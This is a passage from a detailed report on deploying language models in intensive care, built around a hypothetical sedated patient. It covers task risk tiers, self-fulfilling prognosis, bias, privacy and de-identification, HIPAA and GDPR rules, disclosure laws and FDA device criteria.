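Devanand and colleagues require someone to verify a round summary against the record, but the round is a poor place to do it. In a study cited by Verma and colleagues, 96% of patient presentations on intensive care rounds misreported at least one laboratory result, and the team noticed only 7.8% of the errors. It would be safer for the nurse to read out the infusion rates from the pumps and for the pharmacist to report drug reactions from the full file before anyone looks at the summary. The team could then compare the summary with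 what the nurse and pharmacist reported.

### Four tasks for Doreen Pike

The tiers work better for some of Pike's needs than for others:

| Task | Tier in the framework | Tier that the consequences support | What the unit could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft her discharge summary for the ward | 1 | 1 for the narrative, 2 for drugs, allergies and limits on treatment | Have a pharmacist check the Tier 2 parts |
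| Summarize her stay for the day-nine round | 2 | 2 | Check the 2013 note before deciding on the penicillin |
| Choose her next vancomycin dose | 3 | 3 | Use the existing dosing protocol and the pharmacist |
| Summarize her recorded wishes for a family meeting | 1 | 2 at least | Show the 2025 note word for word |

The last row shows the biggest disagreement. Devanand and colleagues put summaries of "goals-of-care discussions", which are conversations about what treatment should achieve, in Tier 1 and end-of-life decisions in Tier 3. For a sedated patient, the summary may be the main thing the family and doctors consult when they make an end-of-life decision.

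The same text can also fall into two tiers. A handover note is Tier 1 and a round summary is Tier 2, but the day team may read the night doctor's handover note on Pike during its round. A unit should classify such text by its riskiest likely use.

### Predictions that make themselves come true

Before Pike's team decides on a tracheostomy, someone will want to know her chances, and a language model can produce a plausible estimate. The review *Applications of generative artificial intelligence in outcome prediction in intensive care medicine* cites a Swiss study of cardiac arrest patients in which ChatGPT-4 had an area under the curve of 0.85, against 0.83 for established clinical scores. But Shi and colleagues describe a specialised model that predicted hospital deaths from intensive care notes better than any of 34 language models, so a general chatbot isn't an obvious choice for predicting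 outcomes.

Accuracy on past patients is also a weak reason to allow a task when the prediction can change the outcome. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) give the example of a hospital that offers ECMO (a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body) only to patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model gives a patient with lung failure after a stem-cell transplant a 9% chance, so the patient doesn't get ECMO and dies. When engineers retrain the model on such cases, its prediction falls to 0%. Transplant patients could then miss out on ECMO indefinitely, even if it had improved enough to save some of them.

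Simple arithmetic shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose 40% of patients like Pike would survive with continued treatment, and that everyone whose treatment doctors withdraw dies. If withdrawal is unrelated to a patient's real chances:

observed survival = survival with full treatment × (1 − share of patients whose treatment doctors withdraw)

Suppose 40% of a group of patients would survive if doctors continued treatment for everyone. If doctors withdraw treatment from half the group, 20% survive, and a model trained on those records predicts 20% survival. If that lower figure leads doctors to withdraw treatment from three-quarters of the next group, 10% survive. The prediction looks pessimistic only to someone who knows that 40% could have survived.

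Even without AI, doctors have always made pessimistic predictions and acted on them, and models trained on hospital deaths can learn that pattern. *Development and external validation of an interpretable machine learning model*, a study of patients with brain injuries and other acute neurological illness, warns that such a model may learn past habits of limiting treatment along with biological risk. A language model that reads the notes may be especially prone to this, because a phrase like "family meeting about comfort care" strongly predicts death.

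*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests a partial solution: giving less weight in training to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. AI predictions might then be no more self-fulfilling than doctors' own. But those outcomes are hard to identify. Dropping every patient whose doctors limited treatment would leave mostly patients with better prospects, making the model too optimistic. A hospital also can't reweight the training data of a general-purpose model that it rents.

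Balcarcel and colleagues prefer models that estimate a patient's outcome under each treatment option. For Pike, such a model would give one estimate with a tracheostomy and another without. These models need data from randomized trials or strong assumptions about why doctors chose each treatment. Balcarcel and colleagues also suggest randomly assigning whole units to use a model or not, which would show whether using it affects survival.

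If a research project does show Pike's family a prognosis, the format matters. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist for AI in palliative care, favours a range, or a best, worst and most likely case, over a single number. Under the framework, developers should also specify who will deliver the news.

### What Pike said in 2025

Pike made her wish conditional on a likely recovery, so whether it supports a tracheostomy depends on her prognosis. A doctor who asks the model to summarize her wishes will naturally ask next whether recovery is likely, which is a Tier 3 question.

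A summary can also distort a patient's wish by shortening it. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine*, Cheungpasitporn, Thongprayoon and Kashani propose that models write goals-of-care summaries from old notes, advance directives and family discussions. Their sample output states that the patient "previously expressed preference for comfort-oriented care if mechanical ventilation required". That sentence would be wrong about Pike and could lead to her death.

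Some evidence suggests that models can help here. In a study reviewed by Shi and colleagues, researchers simulated urgent decisions for 50 patients who couldn't speak for themselves and whose values were recorded in various formats. The models correctly identified the treatments in question in 88% of cases, and their recommendations scored well for matching the patients' values. But written scenarios usually state those values clearly, while Pike's are in one clinic note among hundreds of pages.

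Finding that note is the useful part of the task, and a model may do it better than a doctor with ten minutes. But the model shouldn't decide how much weight the note deserves. Pike was talking in a clinic about living on a ventilator, and may not have been thinking of a tracheostomy for a few weeks. Her sister may know what she meant by "recovery". The model should present the note with its date and the name of the doctor who wrote it, so that the doctors treating Pike can discuss it with her sister.

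### Unequal errors

A model can work well on average and badly for some groups of patients. Devanand and colleagues point out that developers train many models mainly on data from wealthy Western countries, which may leave them less reliable for Indigenous patients, minorities and people who don't speak English. Intensive care records can add to the problem, because a patient whose earlier care took place abroad, or whose family needed an interpreter, may have fewer notes for the software to find.

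The wording of notes may also introduce bias. Shi and colleagues describe CARE-SD, a tool for detecting language in intensive care notes that stigmatizes patients or casts doubt on what they say. Its developers drew up lists of 127 stigmatizing expressions and 58 markers of doubt. If a nurse writes that a patient "claims" to be allergic to penicillin, a model summarizing the note might leave out the allergy or present the doubt as a clinical finding.

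Hospital-wide averages can hide large gaps between patient groups. Suppose a tool omits a serious fact from 4% of summaries for patients who speak the local language and 14% for those who need an interpreter. If a tenth of patients need an interpreter, the overall rate is 5%, which looks acceptable. Detecting the gap would take about 130 patients in each group, with one summary each, and a small unit might take years to admit that many patients who need interpreters.

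Test charts are faster. The unit could copy Pike's chart, change only her first language or ethnic group, and run each version through the model many times. The 2013 note should appear in the output equally often for every version. This test wouldn't reveal gaps caused by missing records, so the set should also include real charts from patients whose medical histories are short or from other countries.

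Prognosis is a riskier task to allow. If doctors at a hospital used to withdraw treatment earlier from disabled patients than from others, a model trained on its records could predict worse survival for disabled patients, and the prediction would look accurate when tested on the same records. Reviewers would have to compare how often doctors limited treatment for equally ill patients with and without disabilities, because comparing the model's accuracy between the two groups wouldn't reveal the problem.

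### Whether better models should move the tiers

A framework based on a search that ended in January 2025 may be too strict for later models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet omitted less than half as much as its predecessor, and GPT-5 mini scored highest in *Enhancing large language model clinical support information with machine learning risk*, a feasibility study of intensive care advice that also tested GPT-4o. Even the newest models in the studies above, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, now have successors. Withholding a good tool can also harm patients. If software chose vancomycin doses more safely than tired doctors do, banning it would leave some patients with kidney damage they could have avoided.

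Devanand and colleagues reply that consequences set the tier, whatever the model. A fatal dose is just as fatal when a better model recommends it. That is true, but it covers only part of the risk:

expected harm = chance of an error × chance that nobody catches it × harm if nobody does

A better model reduces the first term but doesn't change the last. It can also worsen the middle term, because people check reliable tools less. If errors fall by three quarters, from 2% to 0.5%, but doctors go from catching 60% of them to catching 20%, uncaught errors fall only by half, from 0.8% to 0.4%.

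Devanand and colleagues also consider both consequences and capability. They justify Tier 3 partly by saying that its tasks exceed the "current validated capabilities" of general-purpose models, which implies that validation could change which tasks belong there. The most sensible reading is that a task with more serious consequences needs more proof, which only a sufficiently capable system can supply.

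High-risk tasks require substantial evidence. To show with 95% confidence that a dosing tool makes a dangerous error less than once in 1,000 doses, a hospital would need about 3,000 doses in a row without one. Showing that a tool saves lives takes even more work, because a trial would need roughly 3,100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 25% to 22%. It would need more if it randomized whole units instead of individual patients.

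Trials of that size are possible. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports one with 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in Kenya, where 103 clinical officers worked with or without a language model for about three months. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the model and 2.0% without it, and the adjusted result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase. The researchers found no sign of harm. Most of those patients were far less ill than Pike, so the result can't justify moving an intensive care task to a lower tier.

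Vancomycin dosing would be a reasonable task to study early. The software could first run without showing its output while pharmacists choose the doses, and blood levels would soon show whether those doses were right. Predictions about withdrawing life support are much harder to test, because once treatment stops nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered.

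## Confidentiality, consent and telling patients

An intensive care unit sends patient data somewhere every time it gives a language model a task. To find Doreen Pike's 2013 allergy note, the software has to open years of her records. Those records may include things she told only one doctor, and she has been too ill to consent to the software reading them.

### Where Pike's record can leak

Suppose a night doctor pastes the 2013 note into a public chatbot on a phone to get a quick explanation. The hospital has no contract with the company behind the chatbot, so under US law the doctor has almost certainly disclosed the note unlawfully, and the hospital may have to notify Pike. Staff are more likely to obey a ban on pasting if the hospital gives them an approved tool that does the same job.

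An approved tool often sends a patient's notes to a vendor over an encrypted connection. The vendor's servers normally have to decrypt the notes before the model can process them. This encryption therefore protects the notes from someone who taps the connection, but not from an intruder on the vendor's servers.

The vendor may also store the prompts, which contain the notes, so that its engineers can investigate faults or misuse. A court can override its promise to delete them later. In The New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI, a US court ordered the company in May 2025 to keep even consumer chats that users had deleted. That duty ended in September and did not cover ChatGPT's enterprise version, which is one reason the type of contract matters.

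A system that uses retrieval may build a search index, an easily forgotten copy of most of the chart in small pieces. A hospital that corrects or deletes a note has to update this index too. Software can also put one patient's data into another's notes, which is both a safety error and a breach of confidentiality. Users of Canvas Medical's tool reported this happening.

Monitoring creates another copy of the patient's notes, because a full MedLog record includes the notes that the model received. The log therefore needs the same protection as the chart. Engineers who have no reason to open a patient's chart may work with the log every day.

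Answering a question about Pike doesn't change the model, so her record can't surface in another hospital's answers that way. It can get into the model only if someone later uses the stored text for training. *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use*, from the Texas Academy of Family Physicians, passes on advice to make sure stored text isn't used this way. Pierce (2025), in *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*, likewise tells doctors to review how vendors use the data a tool collects.

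### Three places to run the model

A hospital can run a model on its own servers (as Louvain does), rent servers in a cloud account it controls, or buy a finished service from a vendor.

| | Own servers | Hospital-controlled cloud | Vendor's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could read the notes | Hospital staff, and anyone who breaks in | The same people and, in principle, some of the cloud company's engineers | The same people, plus the vendor's staff and subcontractors |
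| Who decides how long to keep prompts | The hospital | The hospital | The vendor, within the contract |
| Who can change the model | The hospital | The hospital, if it installs a downloadable model | The vendor |
| Main weakness | The hospital has to secure the servers itself | One wrong setting can expose many records | The hospital can't inspect much of what it relies on |

Running the model locally keeps records from the vendor but not from the hospital's own staff, who sometimes look up neighbors or celebrities. A small hospital may also be worse at keeping out intruders than a large cloud company. According to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), the strongest general models are hosted services, but research agreements and hospital policies often forbid sending notes to them. For many hospitals, a controlled cloud account is probably the best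 compromise if someone checks its settings regularly.

### Why removing names is not enough

Hospitals often try to lower these risks by de-identifying records, which means removing the details that reveal whose they are. US law offers a checklist for this, called Safe Harbor, that covers 18 kinds of identifier, including names, phone numbers and all dates more exact than a year.

Software that removes identifiers can do well on one set of notes and badly on another. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* cites a test on nursing notes from PhysioNet, the archive that hosts MIMIC. A model trained on a different collection found 39% of the names, while tools that used dictionaries found 97%.

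Even 97% is low for a long record. Suppose the names of Pike and her relatives appear 100 times in her notes. The better tools would leave about three of them in, and if each miss were independent, the chance of removing all 100 would be 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰). In practice, software tends to miss the same name repeatedly, and it may miss "Pike" because it is also an ordinary word. Published success rates may also be too high, because the people who marked the identifiers in the test notes may have missed some. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports identifiers that both the software and the people marking the notes had missed.

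A record without names can still point to one person. Suppose an intensive care unit admits 1,000 patients a year. Half are women, an eighth are in their late sixties, a tenth have pneumonia, and a tenth need a ventilator for more than a week. If these facts were unrelated, fewer than one patient a year would match all four:

1,000 × 1/2 × 1/8 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 0.6

Pike's neighbors probably know all four facts about her, and Safe Harbor allows all four to stay in the record. A neighbor with access to the de-identified data could find her and read the rest of her record. A nine-day stay with hourly measurements contains thousands of details, so anyone who already has a small part of her chart could match it to the rest.

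Language models can also do some of the work of re-identification. *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling* (2025) describes a system that searches background documents for relevant passages, then uses a model to fill in the removed text. The system recovered up to 80% of that text and did better with more background documents. The clinical notes in the test were synthetic, so the figure may not apply to real charts.

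Despite its limits, de-identification stops casual readers from recognizing a patient and reduces the damage from a leak. Some tools also replace real names with invented ones, so that a real name the software missed doesn't stand out. But a hospital should control who can open the data, and it shouldn't put "anonymous" intensive care records on a public website.

### What a model can memorize

A model trained on patient records can sometimes repeat them word for word. Training raises the probability that the model gives to each token that came next in the training text. If a model gives each token of a 20-token sentence a probability of 50%, its chance of writing that exact sentence is about one in a million. If training raises each probability to 98%, the chance is about 67%.

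Repetition makes this more likely. In intensive care, doctors copy the same paragraph into the progress note each morning, so a sentence about Pike's family could appear in the training data nine times. Removing duplicates before training reduces the risk.

*Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) tested models after further training on medical texts, exam-style questions and real hospital records from more than 13,000 inpatients in the Yale New Haven system. Memorization occurred with all three types of data, and more often than studies of general-purpose models had reported. Some of it was useful, such as recalling a guideline correctly, some was only template wording, and some was harmful because it reproduced sensitive details from the clinical data.

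An accurate guess can look like memorization. If a model predicts that a patient on vancomycin will develop kidney injury, it may have learned only that this is common. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) offers tests for telling the two apart in models trained on codes and measurements. It also includes tests of whether a leak would harm the patient. An attacker who needs ten of a patient's laboratory results to extract an eleventh gains little, but leaking a rare diagnosis or a history of drug use would be more serious.

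A hospital that tunes a model on its own notes can test whether the model has memorized them by adding notes for a few invented patients to the training data, then prompting the model with the first half of each. If the model completes these notes word for word, it can probably do the same with real patients' notes. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. In the European Union, such a model may therefore need the same legal protection as the records.

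### The rules in the United States

The main US law is the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA). Its Privacy Rule generally prohibits using or disclosing identifiable health information without the patient's written authorization. But *Uses and Disclosures for Treatment, Payment, and Health Care Operations*, guidance from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), explains that the rule makes exceptions where the prohibition would interfere with access to good care.

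The most important exception, reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, covers a hospital's own "treatment, payment, or health care operations". Summarizing Pike's chart for her doctor is treatment. The regulations also count quality assessment and patient safety activities as operations, so a hospital can check the summaries for errors without asking her. A study counts as quality assessment only if its main purpose isn't to produce generalizable knowledge.

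Hospitals must also limit what they use or share to the minimum necessary for the purpose. This standard doesn't apply when a provider requests information to treat a patient, though a hospital still has to decide which staff need access to which records. It applies in full to operations such as monitoring, where a hospital may use an entire medical record only if it can justify needing all of it.

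Under HIPAA, a vendor that handles patient data for a hospital is a "business associate" and needs a contract that limits what it may do with the data. When the contract ends, the vendor must return or destroy the data if feasible. The de-identification clause is important because HIPAA no longer applies to records once they are de-identified. If the contract lets the vendor de-identify patient records, the vendor can train products on them. A hospital that doesn't want this has to forbid it in the contract.

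HHS published changes to the Privacy Rule on 19 November 2026. They take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Pennic (2026), in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule*, reports that hospitals must comply by mid-July, with longer to amend some vendor contracts. Hospitals will have 15 days instead of 30 to give patients their records, with one possible extension of 30 days. The rule also defines an electronic health record broadly, to include information that clinicians create, gather, manage or consult. A summary that Pike's doctor pastes into her chart would surely fall within that definition, and one that the doctor only reads might too.

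The separate Security Rule covers technical protection, and HHS hasn't substantially changed it since 2013. In January 2025 the department proposed requiring encryption, multi-factor authentication, yearly penetration tests, and written proof every 12 months that vendors use certain safeguards. Higgins and Hafkey (2026), in *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*, report that HHS has reclassified the revision as a "long-term action" and moved the target date from May 2026 to July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS updates HIPAA rulemaking timeframes* (2026) notes that the new date is only a projection. The existing rule therefore still applies, but a hospital can and should require the yearly proof in its own contracts, because a language model vendor may hold more complete patient histories than most of the hospital's other suppliers.

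### The rules in the European Union

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of health data, with listed exceptions. A hospital needs one of those exceptions and a general legal basis under Article 6, such as carrying out a public task. Pike's summary would normally fall under the exception for medical diagnosis and care, which requires professional secrecy and either a basis in EU or national law or a contract with a health professional. Another exception covers the vital interests of a person who can't consent, but a hospital rarely needs it for ordinary treatment.

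The GDPR still covers a record with the names removed if someone could reasonably identify the patient. Whether the patient is identifiable may depend on who holds the record. In September 2025, in a case about the EU's Single Resolution Board, the Court of Justice held that coded data can be personal for the organization with the key without being personal for every recipient. A hospital that replaces Pike's name with a code still has the key, so it can't treat its own copy as anonymous.

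A hospital must carry out a data protection impact assessment before launching a tool that is likely to pose a high risk. The regulation lists large-scale processing of health data as an example. In the assessment, the hospital describes the processing, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out the risks to patients and the measures against them. If a high risk remains, the hospital must consult the data protection authority before launching the tool.

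The risks in such an assessment include physical harm as well as leaks, which matters for decisions like Duke's two-year window. Sending less of Pike's file to the model looks better for confidentiality, and the GDPR requires hospitals to process no more data than they need. A hospital that assessed only the risk of leaks would therefore favor the shorter window and overlook the allergy.

The European Health Data Space, a regulation that took effect in March 2025, will matter mostly for the reuse of records outside a patient's care. Most of its rules on such reuse apply from March 2029. Researchers and companies will be able to apply to a national body for a permit to use records, including to train and test medical AI. They must work in a secure computer system and may take out only anonymous results. Patients' data are included by default. Patients can opt out at any time without giving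 a reason, but those who are sedated for weeks can't do so during that time.

### Which uses need consent

Consent to a treatment is separate from permission to use a record. Pike's doctors need consent for a tracheostomy, either from her or through whatever process applies when she can't decide, but they usually don't need permission to have software summarize her chart beforehand.

| Use of Pike's record | United States | European Union |
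|---|---|---|
| Her doctor gets a summary | No authorization, because this is treatment | Usually no consent, because this is care |
| The hospital checks summaries for errors | No authorization, because this is operations | Usually no consent, if national law covers quality and management of care |
| Researchers study the summaries for publication | Her authorization, or a waiver from a review board | Explicit consent, or a research law with safeguards |
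| A vendor trains a product for other customers | Her authorization, unless someone de-identifies the data first or a board grants a research waiver | Explicit consent or another specific legal basis, and from 2029 possibly a Health Data Space permit |

US law protects some parts of a patient's chart more strictly than others. Most uses of psychotherapy notes that a therapist keeps separately require the patient's authorization. Using records from addiction treatment programs generally requires written consent, even for treatment, except in an emergency. A tool that loads the whole record could include both, so the hospital has to filter them out before the model receives anything.

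Monitoring can also become research. Pike's hospital is doing quality work if it counts omissions to fix its own tool, but if it pools charts with nine other hospitals mainly to publish error rates, it is probably doing research and needs a review board. Hospitals should decide which they are doing before they collect the data, because patients who have since died can't be asked for consent.

### When the patient is sedated or confused

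In the United States, HIPAA treats someone who may make medical decisions for a patient under state law as the patient's "personal representative". Depending on the state and on whether Pike has a spouse or children, that could be her sister. The sister could consent to the tracheostomy, guided by what Pike would have wanted, and could also request Pike's records. In England, a sister can't make the decision unless Pike gave her a lasting power of attorney or a court appointed her. Otherwise, the doctors consult the sister and decide in Pike's best interests. The GDPR leaves national law to determine who may consent for an adult.

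The doctors don't need the sister's permission to use the summary tool. Asking for it anyway would give her another decision to make on a terrible day and could wrongly suggest that Pike's treatment depends on the answer. Permission to train a commercial product on Pike's record is different. A personal representative may be legally able to give it, but a relative who is discussing life support with the team can't easily refuse. The hospital should wait to ask until Pike can answer for herself, and keep her record out of the training data until then.

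Patients also have only a limited right to object. Under HIPAA, Pike could ask the hospital to restrict how it uses her record for treatment, but the hospital wouldn't have to agree. Under the GDPR, she could object if the hospital's legal basis for using her record was a public task or its legitimate interests, though the hospital could continue if it showed compelling grounds.

Whether the hospital can honor an objection depends on the tool. Turning off a chat assistant for one patient is fairly easy, but doctors then have to search the chart by hand. The extra time may be acceptable on a ward but not when a patient is bleeding. The software should enforce the restriction before it fetches any data, because the model would have to read the chart to find an objection recorded only as a typed note there.

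A patient who objects after the tool has been used can change less. Nobody can undo a summary that Pike's doctor has already read, but the hospital can still leave her data out of later training and the reference set, and stop using the tool for her. It may have to keep the log of what happened, because an investigator would need it if she had been harmed.

When to tell Pike is a clinical judgment. Many patients are confused for days after sedation, so a form signed on the first morning awake means little. The unit could tell her sister early and tell Pike once she can follow and repeat the explanation, with a short written version to read later. The follow-up clinic is another chance to explain, since patients often remember little of their stay.

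### Whether to tell patients that doctors used AI

*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Kikuchi, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. Of these, 72% said it was extremely or very important that a doctor or other provider tell them about using AI in their care.

In the same survey, only 16% of the public thought their providers had ever used AI in their care, and 46% didn't know. Ashoo (2026), in *Disclosure Without Control*, a physician's newsletter, compares this with an American Medical Association survey in which 81% of physicians reported using AI. The gap is smaller than it looks, because the 81% includes 9% of physicians who weren't sure which of the listed uses applied to their practice, and a doctor who uses AI to search the literature hasn't necessarily used it in a given patient's care.

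Hospitals disagree about whether to disclose AI use to patients. In September 2026, *Should hospitals tell patients when AI is involved in their care?* (Bruce, 2026) covered a debate between Mass General Brigham's chief health information officer, the head of the company K Health and a cardiologist at a federal research agency.

*Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose*, in the Michigan Law Review, argues on legal grounds that patients should know when AI becomes a meaningful participant in a diagnosis or treatment decision. US courts already treat a change of surgeon or a trainee's participation as relevant to consent, and the paper applies the same reasoning to AI. Its proposed rule would not require a technical explanation, nor would it give patients a veto or a right to AI-free care.

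There is also a practical argument for telling relatives, and it is especially strong in intensive care. A relative who knows that software compiled the history may correct it. If someone told Pike's sister that the summary lists no allergies, she might mention the amoxicillin.

There are serious objections to giving families in intensive care a detailed form about AI. Hospitals don't announce the other software they use, and AI is now in so many products that a complete notice would be long and go unread. A notice that offers no choice may also worry patients without helping them, and the hospital might then act as if the patient had accepted the risk. Families in intensive care already receive more information than they can absorb.

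These objections are weaker against a brief disclosure of a sentence or two. The threshold in *Algorithmic Medicine and the Duty to Disclose* is sensible for diagnostic software but hard to apply to summaries. Pike's summary contains no advice, yet the omission of one note could determine which antibiotic she gets. A hospital could tell every patient or representative that software helps prepare summaries and that staff can make mistakes when using it. It could then explain more when AI played a direct part in a major decision.

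### What US state law requires

House Bill 149, one of two Texas laws directly relevant here, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It requires providers to tell patients or their guardians about AI used in their treatment by the date of treatment. In an emergency, they must do so as soon as reasonably possible, according to *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law*, from the medical liability insurer TMLT. The notice must be conspicuous and in plain language. Pike arrived in septic shock, so a Texas hospital could treat her first and tell her representative soon afterwards.

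It is less certain whether this duty applies to a summary that only doctors read. The law firm Reed Smith calls the wording "clunky" and expects the authorities to require notice when consumers interact with an AI system, but Pike never interacts with the summary tool. A cautious hospital would give the notice anyway, since doing so takes little effort.

The second Texas law, Senate Bill 1188, has applied since September 2025. It lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis or treatment if they personally review all AI-generated content before making a clinical decision and disclose the use of AI to patients, as JD Supra's *New Year, New AI Rules* explains. If "AI-generated content" includes summaries, a doctor who only skims one might not comply.

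California's AB 3030 is narrower. Fenwick's *The New Regulatory Reality for AI in Healthcare* explains that it requires a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human provider when generative AI produces a message to a patient that contains clinical information. The law exempts messages that a licensed provider has read and reviewed. It could apply to an automated update for Pike's sister, but not to a summary for her doctor.

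Utah has also passed a law on AI in clinical care, and Illinois, Nevada and Utah have laws on AI in mental health services, according to the AMA's *State legislative update*. Most states have no specific rule for a hospital summary tool. A hospital group that operates in several states may find it simplest to follow the Texas timetable everywhere.

### Monitoring needs more access than the tool

Reviewers can find some omissions, such as Pike's 2013 note, only by reading more of the record than the model received. A unit that checks 60 summaries a month would open up to 720 long charts a year to people who aren't treating those patients.

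Under HIPAA's minimum-necessary standard, a hospital needs a written reason to give reviewers a patient's whole chart. Checking for omissions justifies this because it can't be done with part of a chart, but measuring response times does not. The hospital can also reduce how much people read by having them check only the claims that a judge model flags, and by reviewing full charts for omissions in a smaller random sample.

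A reference set of invented patients like Pike uses no real patient's data, so a hospital can share it with a vendor. But invented charts are tidier than real ones, so the unit could use the invented charts for routine retests and keep real charts on its own servers for a yearly check. It could also delete the full text in its logs after, say, 90 days unless someone has reported a problem, and keep only the model version, the time and the reviewers' verdict. Staff could then no longer work out why an older summary went wrong, as with the reduced version of MedLog.

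Reviewers can work without patients' names on old cases, but removing names could be dangerous for patients who are still in the unit. A reviewer who finds the amoxicillin reaction on the morning of day nine must be able to identify the patient at once and call her doctor before the first dose.

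## When the software counts as a medical device

A hospital that checks its summaries of Doreen Pike's stay mostly does so by choice. The law requires the manufacturer to produce evidence before sale and to monitor the product afterwards only if the software counts as a medical device.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually has to show, through 510(k) clearance, that it is as safe and effective as a similar device already on the market. A high-risk device needs stronger evidence, normally from clinical studies. After sale, the maker has to investigate complaints and correct faults. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains that software outside the legal definition of a device doesn't have to meet these requirements, before or after sale.

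Clearance means that someone outside the company has examined the evidence, but it doesn't prove that the tool helps patients, because many 510(k) applications contain no clinical trial. With exempt software, a hospital has only its own tests and whatever the vendor chooses to share.

The FDA applies the definition of a medical device to each function of a product separately. A chart assistant could therefore combine an exempt summary tool and a regulated dose calculator in one chat box.

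### The four US criteria

Congress created the exemption for clinical decision support in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) recounts. Software is exempt only if its intended use meets all four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a laboratory testing device, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body.
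2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so not to rely primarily on the software.

Software that advises patients or relatives fails the third criterion, so a tool that recommended a decision about the tracheostomy to Pike's sister would be a device.

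*Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the FDA interprets the criteria. The FDA issued this guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, and a court could interpret the statute differently. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics of the previous version, from 2022, argued that the FDA was adding conditions that Congress never wrote.

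The new version is more permissive, especially about software that gives a single answer. The FDA still considers a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction to fail the third criterion. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the agency doesn't intend to enforce the device rules. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the FDA can withdraw this enforcement discretion later.

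One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The FDA does not list allergies among the inputs. Any sensible maker would add them, but the FDA would not review the product to make sure.

### When repeated measurements become a pattern

The first criterion rules out more software in intensive care than elsewhere. The FDA defines a pattern as "multiple, sequential, or repeated measurements" of a signal or from a system that measures the body. A single blood pressure is medical information, and routine vital signs from separate visits generally don't amount to a pattern either. The agency describes a continuum between one sample and a continuous stream, and gives examples:

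| Data and purpose | How the FDA classifies the software |
|---|---|
| Hourly oxygen and heart rate readings, for instance from the health record, to warn of deterioration | Device, because the readings form a pattern |
| Readings from a continuous glucose monitor every 30 minutes, to warn of low blood sugar | Device, for the same reason |
| Repeated troponin tests over 24 hours, to estimate the size of a heart attack | Device, for the same reason |
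| Daily results of a basic metabolic panel, to suggest several options for intravenous fluids | Exempt if the clinician can review the basis |
| A lung patient's average daily steps, to suggest follow-up options | Exempt on the same condition |

Intensive care units commonly chart vital signs every hour or more often, so the hourly example describes their ordinary data. Taking the readings from the record instead of directly from the monitor makes no difference. The same software might pass on a general ward where nurses measure vital signs three times a day.

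Pike's creatinine is part of the basic metabolic panel. Her values of 1.1, 1.9 and 2.6 over nine days look more like the daily panel than the troponin tests, so software could probably comment on them without failing the first criterion. The FDA doesn't say how many readings per day turn separate results into a pattern.

A separate exemption covers software that only stores or displays results. Software that lists a patient's hourly oxygen readings probably stays within the exemptions, but if it infers from them that the patient's lungs are getting worse, it is interpreting a pattern and may fall outside them.

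### How urgency counts

The FDA does not consider software for "a critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet the fourth criterion, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the software's advice. The agency adds that urgency increases automation bias.

The FDA also considered urgency under the third criterion until January 2026, and Gonzalez and Newberger found the change confusing. The 6 January version of the guidance removed all but one mention of urgency from its discussion of the third criterion, but its examples still described urgent software as failing both the third and fourth criteria. The FDA deleted the remaining mention on 29 January but kept the examples. FDA staff confirmed at a public briefing in March, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), that urgency now matters only for the fourth criterion.

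Gonzalez and Newberger see no practical difference in which criterion software fails, because failing any one makes it a device. But the difference matters for enforcement discretion, which covers only software that fails the third criterion and meets the rest. An urgent tool fails the fourth, so it isn't covered.

It is also unclear how near a predicted event must be for the FDA to regulate the software. The FDA would not regulate a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart problems, but it would regulate one that predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. In March, however, an FDA official said in answer to a question that predicting harm within 24 hours does not necessarily rule out exemption. The best available test is whether the clinician has time to check the software's claims before acting. Checking the few claims behind one decision might take two minutes, which is easy when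 planning a non-urgent change of treatment but not while a patient's blood pressure is collapsing.

FDA staff said in March that software doesn't automatically count as a device because it is used in an acute care setting or for intensive care patients. They also said that a function using a language model can meet the fourth criterion if it gives the clinician enough information to review the basis of its recommendations.

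### Four tools for Pike

| Tool | Likely status in the US | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Note drafter, which turns the conversation on the round into a progress note | Not a device | It records the team's decisions and adds no advice |
| Record summarizer, which writes the day-nine summary | Probably exempt | The doctor can open its sources, and it doesn't interpret hourly readings |
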